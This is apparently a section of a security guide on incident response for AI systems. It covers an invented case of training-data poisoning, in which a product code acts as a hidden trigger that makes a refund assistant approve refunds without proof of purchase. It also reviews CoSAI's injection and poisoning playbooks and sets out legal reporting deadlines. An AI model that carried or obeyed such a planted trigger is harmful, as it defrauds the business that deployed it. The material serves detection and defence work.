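In the second invented case, a shop's support assistant can approve refunds, and the shop tunes it every month on past conversations. On Monday, a scan of the new training data flags 260 conversations from 52 accounts. Each conversation contains the same unusual product code, followed by a refund without proof of purchase. Version 9 of the model is in use, and version 10 is due on Friday.

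The model owner halts version 10 and requires a person to approve every refund. The SOC preserves the datasets, weights and account records. Since the flagged conversations are new, the team expects version 9 to be clean. The testers add the code to 200 refund requests that lack proof of purchase, and version 9 approves 158 of them. Version 8 approves 155, but version 7 approves only four, the same number as without the code.

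Version 8 is therefore the first affected version. Its training data contains another 240 planted conversations, which entered before the shop began scanning. On Tuesday the shop rolls back to version 7. Version 7's training data doesn't cover products launched in the past two months, so staff answer questions about them.

The team removes all 500 planted conversations from the training data. It also finds and has to remove 31 live conversations in which someone used the code to get a refund from version 8 or 9. The SOC closes the accounts involved, and the finance team tries to recover the $2,900 in refunds.

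The developers retrain from version 7's weights. The new model approves eight of 400 requests containing the code, or 2%, the same rate as the clean version. The shop releases it to 5% of customers first and keeps human approval for refunds while monitoring it for two weeks. The model owner and the SOC then close the case together, and the code is added to the tests for every later version.

### CoSAI's two sample playbooks

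Version 1.0 of CoSAI's framework, from October 2025, includes sample playbooks for both kinds of attack. They use CACAO, a standard format that lets security software run some steps and assign others to people.

The injection playbook scans user messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. If it finds none, it ends. Otherwise it branches by source:

| Source of the injection | First response |
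|---|---|
| User message | Suspend the session and ask a person to review the prompts |
| Retrieved content | Validate the document more strictly, lower its rank or remove content |
| Agent configuration | Take the agent offline and start a security review |

All three branches then alert the SOC and log the incident. Acting before the alert is sensible for one session, but taking an agent offline can be disruptive enough to need a person's approval. The branch for retrieved content does too little. In the email case, it would have dealt with the document but left the session running, even though the assistant had already read it. The playbook also has no step for copying evidence, searching other sessions or testing the repair.

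The poisoning playbook ends after its scan and human review, whether or not the reviewer confirms poisoning. In the refund case, a team that followed only this playbook could have found the planted conversations on Monday and still released version 10 on Friday. *Defending AI Systems*, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) announcement of the framework, says every playbook includes containment steps and recovery procedures, but this one has neither. CoSAI labels it a detection playbook, so a company could reasonably use it as the first part of a longer response.

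CoSAI's injection playbook uses a playbook type and a step type that aren't on CoSAI's lists of permitted types. The playbook's type is "incident-response", but the framework lists only attack, detection, engagement, investigation, mitigation, notification, prevention and remediation. The playbook also has two "decision" steps, but the framework uses "if" and "switch" steps for choosing between branches.

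Some of the mismatches are more serious than others, because the standard itself, OASIS Open's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, recommends the eight playbook types but requires every step to use a type from its fixed list. The "decision" steps therefore break the standard, as does the missing version field. The poisoning playbook uses permitted types, but its action steps leave out who or what carries them out, which the standard also requires. Software that enforces the standard should reject both playbooks as printed.

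A company can correct the injection playbook by replacing the first decision with the OASIS Open standard's "if-condition" and the second with a "switch-condition", then filling in the missing fields. In the poisoning playbook, it can add a condition after the review so that, if the reviewer confirms the finding, a "playbook-action" step starts a second playbook that halts releases, preserves the evidence and alerts the people responsible. The standard also lets each step have a time limit and a separate path for failures, so a session that doesn't suspend within a minute could go to the analyst on call.

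### Reporting duties

Most reporting duties depend on what an attack did and whom it affected, not on whether it was an injection or poisoning. CoSAI names five of the laws below but gives no deadlines, and it advises companies to consult a lawyer. These are the main rules as they bear on AI incidents:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | In force |
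| NIS2 | Important organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice and a month after that for a final report | In force through national laws |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Four hours after classing an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | In force |
| HIPAA | US health providers and insurers | 60 days at most to tell the people affected | In force |
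| CIRCIA | US critical infrastructure companies | 72 hours | Applies once the government's final rule takes effect |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Usually 15 days | Tied to high-risk rules that the EU has postponed |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lengthening the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, so the legal team should check the current text. The GDPR lets a company send an incomplete report and add details later. In the email case, waiting for the engineer's tests or the end of the watch period would not have extended the deadline.

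The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's rules that define and govern high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The Act's general application date was originally 2 August 2026.

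The postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act, whereas Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But Article 73 applies only to systems that Chapter III classes as high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. A provider should get legal advice before relying on that reading. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception and have to comply by August 2030. A provider that redesigns an older system after an attack should check whether the change counts as significant.

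Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office will receive serious incident reports for the systems it supervises, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The regulation also lets the office order a company to keep data and documents, which is another reason to suspend routine deletion early. The European Commission was preparing guidance on serious incident reports when it proposed the changes in November 2025.

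Companies can also report voluntarily. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), offers an encrypted web form for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities. A useful report on the email case would include the sender, the hash and the outside address, but not the customers' data. If the company includes the malicious text, it should mark it clearly and send it as a separate file, since the recipient may also use an AI assistant to read reports.
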